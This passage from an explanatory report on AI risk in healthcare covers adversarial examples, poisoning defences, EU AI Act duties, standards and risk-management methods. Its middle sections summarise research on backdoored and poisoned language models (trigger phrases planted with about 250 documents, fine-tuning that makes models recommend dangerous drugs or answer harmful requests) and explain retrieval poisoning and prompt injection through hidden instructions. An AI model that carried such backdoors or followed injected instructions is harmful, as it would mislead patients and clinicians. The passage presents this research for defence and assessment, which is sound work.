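But these patterns do not explain every adversarial example. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes examples that use them from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues accept that there may be other causes, and cite a researcher who constructed adversarial examples that do not depend on useful patterns.

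*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asks whether people would use these patterns if they could see them. In a hospital, for example, a faint texture that predicts pneumonia could be an early sign of disease that radiologists have overlooked, or a trace of the machine used for the sickest patients. Removing the texture would make the model less accurate everywhere in the first case, but more reliable in other hospitals in the second.

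### Is this a data-level risk?

Zhang and colleagues list adversarial attacks among the data-level risks. The manipulation usually enters through data, but it succeeds only because the model is susceptible. Explanations of that susceptibility differ. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) contrasts older accounts, which blamed bugs in the model, with that of Ilyas and colleagues, which is based on features in the data. The paper disputes their conclusion.

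The test used earlier for bias, in which either the data or the model is changed while the other is held fixed, gives mixed results here too. In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt a set of training photographs so that only robust patterns were useful. Ordinary training on the new set produced a model that resisted attacks fairly well. Adversarial training, a defence described below, also produces resistance, but it changes the training objective and keeps the original photographs. The first result is weaker evidence for a fault in the data than it seems, because the researchers needed a model that already resisted attacks to decide which patterns to keep.

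Some attacks change a model's weights directly and leave its training data untouched, so inspecting that data would not reveal them. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes how researchers planted false medical claims in a language model by changing 1.1% of its weights. They tested the method on 1,025 false statements, and the model performed as well as before on other medical tasks.

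The label "data-level" therefore helps in deciding whose access to restrict, but it misleads people about where to look for a remedy. A hospital that took it literally might check every training record and never test how the model behaves under attack. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) reads the AI Act as separating risks by intent instead, with "robustness" covering accidental causes and "cybersecurity" covering deliberate ones.

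### How many poisoned documents does it take?

Language models first learn from a huge collection of text in a stage called pretraining. Much of this text comes from the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the text, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents needed for an attack stayed about the same across the model sizes they tested. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. The documents trained a model to produce gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger phrase. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked at every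 size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

In fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task, the number of poisoned examples also mattered most. Souly and colleagues taught an 8-billion-parameter model to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success.

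These findings do not show that 250 web pages can corrupt a finished chatbot. Gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and the researchers did not test whether it would survive the safety training that developers carry out after pretraining. In a smaller experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) tested whether attacks survive safety training, using models with up to 7 billion parameters. Three of four attacks measurably survived when 0.1% of the training text was poisoned, and the gibberish attack survived at 0.001%. But 0.001% is six times the share that 250 documents made up in the training text of Souly and colleagues' largest model, so neither study shows whether an attack that small would survive safety training.

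Anthropic, an AI developer that took part in the 2025 study, argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because attackers must choose their documents before the defender inspects the data and the trained model. It adds that attackers find it harder to get any document into a training set than to write enough of them. The first argument depends on the defender being able to find 250 documents among billions of words, or guess the trigger. The second is more reassuring for a hospital that trains on its own records than for a developer that collects text from the whole web.

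### Poisoned medical advice

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, tested more harmful behaviour. They fine-tuned several language models on 1,000 discharge notes from an American hospital and kept another 200 for testing. In the poisoned versions of the training data, they used answers with advice against COVID-19 vaccination, a dangerous combination of drugs or orders for needless scans. The table shows how often two of the models gave each kind of advice afterwards.

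| Advice on the test notes | GPT-4o, clean training | GPT-4o, poisoned | Llama-3.3 70B, clean training | Llama-3.3 70B, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends the vaccine | 99.5% | 20% | 100% | 13% |
| Recommends the dangerous drugs | 0.5% | 60% | 5% | 95% |
| Recommends an ultrasound | 50% | 97% | 36% | 100% |
| Recommends an MRI scan | 46% | 97% | 47% | 98% |

General medical exam questions hardly revealed the damage. On one set, GPT-4o answered 79% correctly after training on poisoned vaccine data and 82% after training on the clean version. With the data on scans, it did slightly better after the poisoned training than after the clean training. A hospital that chose a model by its exam results could easily buy a poisoned one.

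However, these models had no trigger and gave the bad advice to most patients, so a hospital that ran a hundred of its own notes through one of them and read the advice on vaccines would soon notice the problem. A backdoor like the one Souly and colleagues planted would be much harder to find, because the advice would look normal until the trigger appeared.

Yang and colleagues also conclude that complex medical tasks require a high proportion of poisoned examples. For CT scans and X-rays, the effect stopped growing only when about 75% of the examples were poisoned. This does not necessarily contradict the finding that a small, fixed number is enough, because the experiments differ. Without a trigger, clean and poisoned examples teach opposite answers to the same question, so their proportions matter. Also, 75% of a pool of 1,000 notes is 750 notes. The share and the number rise together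 in a pool of fixed size, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

The study is best seen as a warning about using models from untrusted sources. Its attacker fine-tunes a whole model and passes it on to others, rather than adding a few records to a hospital's files. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones. But newer models in the study were no safer, and Llama-3.3 was easier to manipulate than the older Llama-2 models.

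#### Poisoned libraries and prompt injection

An attacker may not need to touch a model's training to make it fail. Many medical chatbots look up documents and pass them to the model along with the user's question, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) studies false texts planted among those documents. This is called poisoning, although the texts reach the model during use, not training. In the study, two doctoral candidates in medicine tried to find the planted texts in a pool of 200. Their average F1 score, which is 1 if someone finds every planted text and flags no others, was 0.49 with 20 planted texts and 0.09 with two. Flagging 20 texts at random would score about 0.1 in the first case, so the candidates did better than chance there, but a hospital could not rely on such a check. The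 figures are rough because there were only two readers.

In prompt injection, an attacker gives a language model instructions that its user or operator did not intend. The attacker can type them directly or place them in a web page or document that the model reads. This works because the model receives instructions and information as one stream of text and cannot reliably separate them. Yang and colleagues tested a related case, in which the maker of a medical tool adds instructions that the user never sees. With no change to its training, GPT-4o recommended the vaccine 6% of the time, down from 88%, and the dangerous drugs 61% of the time, up from 1%. The researchers advise making these instructions visible to users. This would expose a dishonest toolmaker, but it would not reveal instructions hidden in a document that the model retrieves.

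### Defences and what they cost

Adversarial training makes the model learn from altered images with their correct labels. In the earlier notation for training, the program minimises

(1/m) · Σ max L(h(x_i + δ), y_i)

where δ is a change to X-ray x_i and the maximum covers every change that the developer decides to allow. The model thus learns from the worst version of each image. In the linear example, the worst version lowers an ill patient's score by 0.01 times the sum of the weights' sizes, so this kind of training tends to shrink that sum.

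Developers measure how well adversarial training works by robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still gets right under attack. In the 2014 experiments with digits, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 10.6% to 82.1%, while ordinary accuracy stayed at about 99%. These early results are too optimistic a guide today, because the digits are easy to read and the researchers tested the network with the same quick, one-step attack that they had used in training. A stronger attack can only lower robust accuracy, so the figure means little unless the developer also states the attack, the size of the allowed changes and the dataset. Vassilev and colleagues report that adversarial training usually reduces accuracy on unaltered data. It also takes much more computing, because the program has to keep finding new attacks as the model changes, and greater robustness can reduce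 fairness between groups.

Many other defences have failed under serious attack. Vassilev and colleagues describe one team that bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and another that defeated 13 published defences with attacks designed for each. In a newer example from Yang and colleagues, rewording users' questions reduced the average success of the fine-tuning attack on GPT-4o by 43 percentage points. When the researchers included reworded questions in the poisoned training, the reduction shrank to 10 points, and on Llama-3.3 rewording no longer helped.

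Randomised smoothing avoids this contest by offering a mathematical guarantee. The system makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, and gives the answer that the model gives most often. If there are two possible answers, an attacker cannot change the result with any alteration shorter than

σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and p is the share of noisy copies that receive the most common answer. The function Φ⁻¹ converts this share into standard deviations of the normal distribution, so 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The length of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels.

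In the earlier linear model, the patient's score is 0.5. If the added noise has a σ of 0.5, about 84% of the noisy copies still have a positive score, so the guarantee covers alterations up to a length of 0.5. It does not cover the attack described earlier, which changes 10,000 pixels by 0.01 each and has a length of 1.0. Smoothing lets the hospital measure how much tampering this patient's result can withstand, but it does not make this model any stronger.

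On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, noise of that size would hide most of the detail in a real X-ray. More noise can extend the guarantee but makes the model less accurate. The guarantee usually covers only some of the test images, and it holds with high confidence rather than certainty because developers estimate p from a limited number of copies. Formal verification avoids this sampling error by proving logically that no allowed change can alter an answer, but it requires too much computation for many large networks.

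#### Controlling the training data

Developers can defend against poisoning by removing suspicious records before training. One early method leaves out any record that makes the model less accurate, and others look for outliers. These filters work better when the attacker has poisoned a fairly large share of the data, so they may work poorly if 250 documents are enough for an attack. They could also remove legitimate records. In the triage example, X-rays from group B might look like outliers only because the group is small, and removing them would leave the model with even fewer examples of that group's patients.

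Another defence limits the damage any one record can do. Developers split the training data into separate parts, train a model on each, and use the majority vote as the prediction. A poisoned record can then affect only one vote. If 50 models vote 40 to 10 for pneumonia, an attacker needs at least 15 poisoned records, each in a different part, to produce even a tie. However, each model is trained on only a fiftieth of the data, which is probably too little for a hospital with few X-rays.

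Controlling where data come from is less elegant but probably more useful to most hospitals. They can record the source of each image, restrict who may change it, and check that nobody has altered it. They should also be careful with systems that keep learning after release. In 2016, Microsoft had to withdraw its chatbot Tay within a day because it learned from what Twitter users told it. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter, which also updated itself continuously. A hospital that retrains its model on new cases to correct for dataset shift is exposed to similar attacks unless somebody reviews those cases first.

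### How realistic are such attacks?

Manipulated data is a risk where someone would profit from a model's failure, which is always the case in fraud detection. Vassilev and colleagues report that the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face recognition in the second half of 2020 in order to claim unemployment benefits fraudulently. People wore masks or used deepfakes or pictures of other people. According to US prosecutors, a man in New Jersey later used wigs to get fake driving licences past the service as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

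Such attackers rarely need the mathematics of adversarial examples. Researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial detector of phishing (fake sites that steal passwords) had marked as uncertain, and found 100 adversarial examples among them. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking or blurring images. The detector passes uncertain cases to human analysts, so the referral worked for these pages. But the sample could not include the pages that matter most, the adversarial ones that the detector had confidently misclassified.

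Attacks on vehicles are possible but less likely. Researchers have made a classifier misread road signs by putting black and white stickers on them. A real attack would have to work from different distances and angles, in changing light and through the vehicle's own camera. It is even harder to fool a system that must first find the sign in a wider scene. Anyone who wants to cause a crash could instead remove the sign. Such attacks are worth testing for because the harm could be severe, but a sign hidden by snow or a branch is a more common danger.

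Yang and colleagues suggest that drug companies or health care providers could manipulate a medical model to serve their own interests. Unnecessary scans, for example, bring in money. But someone who can alter an X-ray between the scanner and the model could probably also alter the patient's report, which would be simpler. None of the real evasion and poisoning attacks on predictive models that Vassilev and colleagues describe comes from medicine. This is only weak evidence that no medical attacks have happened, because a hospital would probably mistake a successful one for an ordinary error.

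*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers on AI safety and sorted them into eight types of risk. Noise and outliers formed the largest group, and adversarial attacks only the sixth largest. Vassilev and colleagues count more than 11,000 papers on attacks against machine learning from 2021 to mid-2024. The first count includes only work presented as safety research, and neither count measures how often attacks harm patients or drivers.

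For a model that reads X-rays, ordinary failures almost certainly matter more than attacks at present. The hypothetical triage model misses 240 ill patients without any attacker, and an attacker would have to alter 240 images to double that number. The Epic sepsis model missed two-thirds of its cases in Michigan without any tampering. A hospital with a limited budget should therefore check its labels, its thresholds and its results for each group before it pays for adversarial training.

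Language models pose a different risk because hospitals often share them. One poisoned model could produce the same bad advice in hundreds of hospitals, even if none of them had done anything unusual. Even if such an attack is unlikely, the possible harm is large enough to justify a few inexpensive precautions, such as getting models only from trusted suppliers and testing each new version on local cases.

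## What does the law require of high-risk systems?

The AI Act imposes legal duties that address most of the risks described so far, but the duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, lists the dangers that these duties address: bias, unpredictable model behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency. Most of the duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name. A hospital that buys and uses the system is a deployer and has fewer duties.

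### Two routes into the high-risk class

A system can be high-risk under the Act because of the product it belongs to or because of its use. Article 6(1) covers AI that is itself a product, or a safety component of one, under the EU product laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices and toys. It applies only if those laws require an outside body to assess the product. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III. The European Commission's examples include scoring exams, sorting CVs and deciding who can get a loan. A provider can argue that an Annex III system poses no significant risk, but must document that assessment and register the system in an EU database.

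The model in the triage example would normally count as high-risk through the product route, because software that helps to diagnose disease is a medical device. In an emergency department, it might also count as a listed use, since Annex III includes emergency patient triage. If a system falls under both routes, its provider follows the assessment procedure for the product.

The 2026 amendment narrowed the product route. A component now counts as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Software that only makes an X-ray machine more convenient to use does not qualify unless a failure could hurt someone. The European Union also moved machinery, such as industrial robot arms, out of the Act's main regime and into the EU's machinery law. The Commission must add matching AI requirements to that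 law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

### Risk management and data

Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks for as long as the system is in use. The provider identifies the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimates them for both the intended use and foreseeable misuse, and takes measures against them. It also tests the system against metrics and thresholds set beforehand, and updates the assessment with evidence from use. The duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or information for users. Nolte and colleagues point out that the provider does not have to remove every risk, but the residual risk must be acceptable.

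This article applies to both data-level and model-level risks. Suppose a company sells the invented triage model only for deciding which X-rays a radiologist reads first. The company should still foresee that a busy hospital might send patients home when the model raises no alarm, and plan for the 240 ill people among them.

Article 10 requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Providers must also examine the data for biases that could harm people or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures against them. They must state their assumptions about what the data measure. The developers of the health-cost software would have had to write down that they were treating cost as a measure of need, and somebody might have questioned it.

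Requiring data to be representative does not ensure that it includes enough examples from smaller groups. A random sample of the patients in the triage example would represent the hospital's patients well, but with four people from group A for every one from group B, it might contain too few X-rays from group B to train a good model for them. The Act also does not choose between the conflicting measures of fairness. One provider could report equal detection rates and another equal false alarm rates, and each could describe its system as checked for bias.

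Comparing groups requires knowing who belongs to each. If the groups differ in ethnic origin, this information is among the special categories that EU data protection law protects most strictly. The Act already allowed providers of high-risk systems to process such data to find and correct bias. A new Article 4a extends this permission to deployers and to other AI systems, where strictly necessary. They may use the data only if no other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be good enough, and nobody may pass it to other parties.

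A hospital could therefore check for itself whether a purchased model misses more illness in one group, although Article 4a does not require it to. Whoever holds the sensitive data must delete them once the bias has been corrected, or earlier if their retention period ends. This is a problem when the patients change, because the dataset shift may reopen a gap between groups, and the hospital would have to collect the sensitive data again to find out.

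### Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

*Article 15* of the EU AI Act (European Commission) requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The table matches these duties and those in Article 10 to the risks in the taxonomy. This matching is an interpretation, because the Act does not divide risks into data-level and model-level categories.

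| Duty | Risk | Where it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Representative data, examined for bias (Article 10) | Data bias | Data |
| Data that suit the setting of use (Article 10) | Dataset shift | Data |
| Consistent performance (Article 15(1)) | Dataset shift, underspecification | Data and model |
| Declared levels of accuracy (Article 15(3)) | Misspecification and other causes of error | Mostly model |
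| Resilience to errors and faults (Article 15(4)) | Out-of-distribution inputs, dataset shift | Data and model |
| Resilience to attacks (Article 15(5)) | Data poisoning, adversarial examples, tampering with models | Data and model |

Nolte and colleagues read Article 15(4) as covering accidental disturbances, such as a new X-ray machine that produces different images, and Article 15(5) as covering deliberate attacks. This matches the distinction in machine learning between natural and adversarial robustness. The EU's 2019 ethics guidelines and 2020 white paper both treated resistance to attack as part of robustness, and EU policy did not separate the two until the Commission's first draft of the Act.

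The separation conflicts with another EU law, the Cybersecurity Act, which defines cyber threats broadly enough to include accidents. A certificate under that law can count as proof of compliance with the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, so it is unclear which definition applies. The 2026 amendment does not settle the question, but it adds a second way to show compliance, for products that meet the requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act.

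The required level of protection is also hard to determine. Article 15(1) requires an "appropriate" level, while Article 15(4) requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, and Article 15(5) only requires them to be "resilient" to attacks. Nolte and colleagues conclude that the Act is stricter about accidents than attacks, and suggest that this is because providers have more control over accidents. Stricter treatment of accidents is sensible for hospitals, where ordinary failures are currently the greater danger, but it rests only on the words "as" and "as possible" in Article 15(4). Even the stricter standard has limits, since a provider may take into account the system's purpose and the state of the art, and must balance robustness against the other requirements.

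Another difficulty is that the provider chooses how to measure accuracy. Developers often express robustness as the difference between a model's accuracy under normal and changed conditions, so a convenient measure can make a fragile model look robust. For example, when the base rate fell in group A, the triage model's accuracy rose slightly even though a much smaller share of its alarms was correct. A provider that reported only accuracy could present the rise as evidence of robustness.

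"Consistent" performance has no definition either. Nolte and colleagues suggest that one could measure it by how much accuracy or robustness varies over time, but some variation is unavoidable, including from random starting values in training. The acceptable amount depends on the use. For underspecified models, a regulator would need a limit on variation to decide when a difference between two versions of the same model is a breach.

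The Act regulates whole systems, whereas most robustness research tests models. Nolte and colleagues argue that a provider should assess each component separately and then combine the results. For the triage system, these would include the software that resizes the X-rays. But separate tests can miss faults that appear only when the parts work together, so the provider should also test the complete system.

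Article 15(4) also requires providers of systems that continue to learn after release to address feedback loops, in which a system's outputs influence its later inputs. A fixed model can have the same problem if its outputs influence later labels, as sepsis alarms may. Nolte and colleagues argue that providers may still have to address such loops under the general duty of accuracy in Article 15(1).

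The list of attacks in Article 15(5) ends with "model flaws", a term with no established meaning in machine learning. It could mean programming errors or any weakness that an attacker can exploit, and the researchers prefer the second reading. They would leave the definition to standards and guidelines.

### Does the Act require uncertainty estimates?

None of these articles requires a system to estimate the uncertainty of its individual predictions. Article 15(3) requires the instructions for use to declare the system's accuracy and the measures used. Article 13, on information for deployers, and Annex IV, on technical documentation, add details such as accuracy for particular groups and known limitations, but do not mention uncertainty estimates. A provider could therefore declare that the triage model detects 80% of ill patients without giving a radiologist any way to tell a clear case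 from a doubtful one.

Article 14, on human oversight, provides an indirect argument for uncertainty estimates. It requires that the people who supervise a system can understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much, and override its outputs. Uncertainty estimates could help with this, but a provider may choose other means.

The omission is defensible because the evidence is mixed on whether clinicians make better decisions when they see a model's uncertainty. A duty to report calibration for each group would be easier to justify, since it would not change what the clinician sees. Such reports would show, for example, that the triage model understates the risk for group B patients for whom it raises no alarm.

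### The new timetable

The EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems shortly before the first were due to apply. The amending regulation is dated 8 July 2026, the day it was signed according to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The European Parliament's research service gives 29 May as the date of adoption, but according to the regulation, the Parliament voted on 16 June and the Council decided on 29 June.

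| Route | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Many systems will remain outside the rules even after these dates. If a provider lawfully sells one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, unless the design changes significantly. A triage product launched in July 2028 could benefit from this exemption for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption spares providers from reassessing old products, but it also gives them a reason to delay major design improvements.

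### Which standards exist?

Many of the unclear terms in Article 15 need technical standards to make them precise. The European Commission has requested standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers do not have to use them. But once the EU's Official Journal lists a standard, a system that follows it has a presumption of conformity, so authorities have to prove that it breaks the law. A standard that has not been listed does not give this presumption. Following an existing international standard may not be enough. The Commission says that the goals of ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI within an organisation, do not match those of the quality management system that the Act requires.

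The first standard written for the Act is EN 18286, which covers quality management (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). CEN and CENELEC, the two European bodies writing most of the Act's standards, adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it has been a harmonised standard since 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. It is the only harmonised standard for the Act so far. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists the others below as still under development.

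| Standard | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management in the provider's organisation | Harmonised |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft |
| prEN 18281 | Evaluating the accuracy of computer vision | Draft |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | Draft |

A provider can therefore follow an official standard for organising its work, but there is not yet one for testing whether its model is accurate, fair or secure. The cybersecurity draft went out for comment in May 2026, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* gives January 2027 as the planned publication date.

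CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft standard prEN 18228, requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". One company could therefore decide that a triage model may miss 5% of ill patients and another that it may miss 20%, and both could follow the draft if they had evidence for their limits.

This flexibility makes sense because the acceptable rate of missed cases depends on whether a missed patient waits a few hours or goes home. The draft also requires providers to take the state of the art into account, which should make a very lenient limit hard to defend when competing products do much better. But the company that profits from the product still sets the limit, so the requirement's effect will depend largely on whether outside assessors challenge the limit itself or only check that the company has one.

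### Is the delay justified?

The European Union says it postponed the rules mainly because both the standards and the national supervisory authorities were late. Without standards, each provider would have to decide what "appropriate" accuracy means, and might pay for tests that a later standard made useless. Countries could also interpret the same words differently. Small companies would find this hardest because they have fewer lawyers and engineers to work out what the law requires.

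The opposite view is that the delay only postpones the problem. CEN and CENELEC missed their original April 2025 deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to the Parliament's research service. The rules for listed uses will now apply in December 2027 whether or not the standards are ready. If they are not, providers could ask for more time for the same reason. Until then, a job applicant rejected by a biased system has to rely on older laws, such as those on discrimination and data protection.

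Delay is probably less harmful for medical devices, which must already pass a safety assessment under the EU's medical device rules, than for hiring software, which has no comparable check before sale. This difference supports the decision to start with the listed uses, but does little to support the exemption for products already on the market. That exemption will last well beyond the time needed to write standards.

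CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure that lets a draft skip the final vote if it gets a positive result when it goes out for comment. The committee then deals with any comments in the next version, so the first may contain faults that somebody has already pointed out. The process has also drawn criticism for its secrecy. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reported a request that the Commission make the standards bodies' work more transparent. Transparency matters more here than for a purely technical standard, because choices about bias and acceptable risk affect people's rights.

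### Rules in the United States

The United States has no general law like the AI Act. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, differs from the Act mainly in being voluntary. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Much as under Article 9, an organisation identifies the risks of a system in its context, measures them and decides what to do about them. Like the European draft standard, the framework lets the organisation decide what level of risk is acceptable.

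Medical devices are under stricter control. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many AI devices before sale and describes the evidence it expects in non-binding guidance. In December 2024, it finalised guidance on how to update a model after approval, a common problem because of dataset shift. The manufacturer can submit a plan that describes the intended changes, how it will test them and what risks they carry. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, the triage model's maker could get advance permission to retrain it on images from new scanners, provided that the retrained model still passed the agreed tests. The AI Act contains a similar rule for systems that continue to learn.

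Colorado's 2024 law was narrower than the AI Act. It required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and health care, whereas the AI Act also covers accuracy and attacks. Legislators began revising the law before it took effect, moving its start from February to June 2026. The 2024 wording shows what Colorado set out to regulate, but it may not reflect companies' current duties.

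## How does a named risk lead to a mitigation?

The AI Act and NIST's framework call for organisations to find, measure and act on risks, but leave most of the method open. *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* adapts a method from the international standards ISO 12100 for machinery and ISO 14971 for medical devices. A team first decides how much risk it will accept. It then identifies what could go wrong, estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, takes measures where the risk is too high, and judges the risk that remains. After release, the team keeps monitoring the product, because no test can cover every situation a complex system will meet.

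The order matters because a team that already knows its results may be tempted to set the limit just below them. The acceptable level of risk depends on the possible damage, the benefit, the cost, and whether people take the risk voluntarily. According to the paper, it comes largely from an unspoken social consensus, which can change. In Germany, for example, public opinion turned against nuclear power after accidents, and government policy soon followed. There is little such consensus on AI yet, so a hospital has to give its own reasons for a limit.

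### One risk, step by step

Suppose the hospital in the triage example wants to deal with its unequal false alarms. Naming the risk "healthy people in group B get false alarms more often than healthy people in group A" lets the hospital test for it by counting false alarms in each group, while "the model is unfair" is too vague to test.

The next step is to find the mechanism. As the comparison of fairness measures showed, the model separates ill from healthy people less well in group B. The cause could be too few X-rays, poor labels or the averaging in training, and a learning curve for group B would help narrow it down.

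The test measures the false alarm rate in each group on X-rays the model has not seen, and it needs enough patients to give a precise estimate. With only 100 healthy people from group B, a true rate of 20% could easily be measured as anything from 12% to 28%. With all 1,600, the range narrows to about 18% to 22%.

The hospital then sets a limit on the gap, say five percentage points. The measured gap is 11.1 points, so the model fails. Suppose the developers collect more X-rays from group B and retrain the model, and group B's false alarm rate falls to 12% while nothing else changes. The number of healthy people in group B who get a false alarm then falls from 320 to 192, and the gap shrinks to 3.1 points, which is within the limit. The limit and the retraining results are invented for this example.

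The model passes, but some risk remains. A healthy person in group B is still 1.35 times as likely to get a false alarm, and the model still misses 80 ill people in that group. The retraining could also have raised the number of missed cases in group A from 160 to 180, which would have left 20 more patients untreated even as false alarms fell. The process in *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* therefore includes a separate check for risks that the measures create.

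### Design first, warnings last

There is often more than one way to reduce a risk. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which advises people who write safety standards, ranks the options. Engineers should first try to make the design safe. If they can't, they should add safeguards, and if neither is possible, they must at least inform users about the risk.

In the triage example, a safe design would use the alarms only to decide which X-rays a radiologist reads first, so that no patient goes home without a radiologist's reading. A safeguard would be a check that sends children's X-rays straight to a radiologist, or a rule that puts every image into the ordinary queue if the software crashes. Information for users would include the fact that half the alarms are wrong.

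Safety margins are another kind of safeguard. Engineers keep a crane's load well below its breaking point because they know that point only roughly. A hospital can similarly have a radiologist decide every case with a score near the threshold, say from 0.3 to 0.7. This works only if the scores reliably indicate uncertainty.

The ranking makes sense because a safe design, unlike a warning, protects patients even when nobody is paying attention. In the experiments described earlier, seeing a model's uncertainty did not always improve clinicians' decisions. Warnings can even mislead. If the hospital told its radiologists that false alarms are more common among healthy people in group B, some might take group B's alarms less seriously, even though those alarms are right just as often as group A's.

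A safe design can also remove much of the benefit. If radiologists read all 10,000 X-rays, the hospital finds urgent cases sooner but saves no reading time. If they read only the 1,920 with an alarm, it saves a lot of time but misses 240 ill patients. The ranking is not enough to make this choice, so the process also includes comparing risks with benefits.

### From a leak rate to a grade

Eticas, a company that audits AI systems, has published a detailed example of how to turn a named risk into a judgment. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) argues that naming a risk is the easy part of an audit. The taxonomy lists 70 risks in ten categories and separates each risk from its mechanisms and causes.

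They use "mechanism" to mean only the way a risk becomes visible. For example, the risk may be that a protected group gets worse outcomes. One mechanism is poorer service for that group, another is a design that shuts out disabled people, and a possible cause is unrepresentative training data. Separating risk, mechanism and cause avoids a problem with IBM's catalogue, where the same shortage of X-rays appeared under three or four headings. It also divides the work sensibly, since an auditor needs to know the mechanism to design a test and an engineer needs to know the cause to make a repair.

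The worked example is a language model that reveals personal data. The test measures how often the model discloses an email address that someone entered earlier during use. Its three versions differ in how many examples of such disclosure the model receives beforehand.

| Examples of disclosure shown | Leak rate | Severity (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1 |
| One | 51% | 4 |
| Three | 84% | 5 |

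The worst severity determines the grade, which is E on a scale from A to E. The auditors also mark the problem as "systemic" because two of the three results have a severity of at least 3. An average would give a leak rate of 45% and hide the most useful finding, that the model protects the address only until somebody applies slight pressure.

The severity thresholds depend on how the data leaks. The highest severity, 5, starts at a leak rate of 60% for data entered during use, but at 30% for personal data that the model memorised in training. A rate of 51% would therefore count as 5 for memorised data instead of 4. The researchers reason that people who type in an address have some idea that they are exposing it, while people whose data were in the training text usually have none.

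Grading by the worst result is reasonable for safety, but it makes the grade depend on how demanding the auditor's tests are. An auditor who ran only the easiest version would have found a severity of 1. Grades from two auditors are comparable only if their tests were equally demanding.

The figures are weak evidence about current models because they come from GPT-4-0314, a version from March 2023. The researchers took them from the published results of the DecodingTrust benchmark instead of running a new audit. They describe the thresholds as a first attempt and have published them only for this example, keeping the rest private as part of the company's expertise. An outsider can therefore repeat this calculation but cannot check whether a grade of E for another risk is justified. The case ends with the grade and does not show how a developer repaired the model or whether a repair worked.

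### A catalogue of 831 mitigations

After a risk is graded, the next step is to choose a mitigation. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) collects 831 proposed mitigations from 13 documents published between 2023 and 2025 by governments, standards bodies and researchers. It sorts them into four categories with 23 subcategories.

| Category | Mitigations | Largest subcategory |
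|---|---|---|
| Operational process | 295 (36%) | Testing and auditing (127) |
| Governance and oversight | 248 (30%) | Risk management (125) |
| Transparency and accountability | 171 (21%) | Risk disclosure (44) |
| Technical and security | 101 (12%) | Model safety engineering (38) |

The other 16 mitigations did not fit any category. They included "avoiding hype" and "safety culture", which are hard to turn into specific actions. The researchers tried using language models to extract the mitigations, but the models sometimes invented, merged or left out entries, so people extracted them instead.

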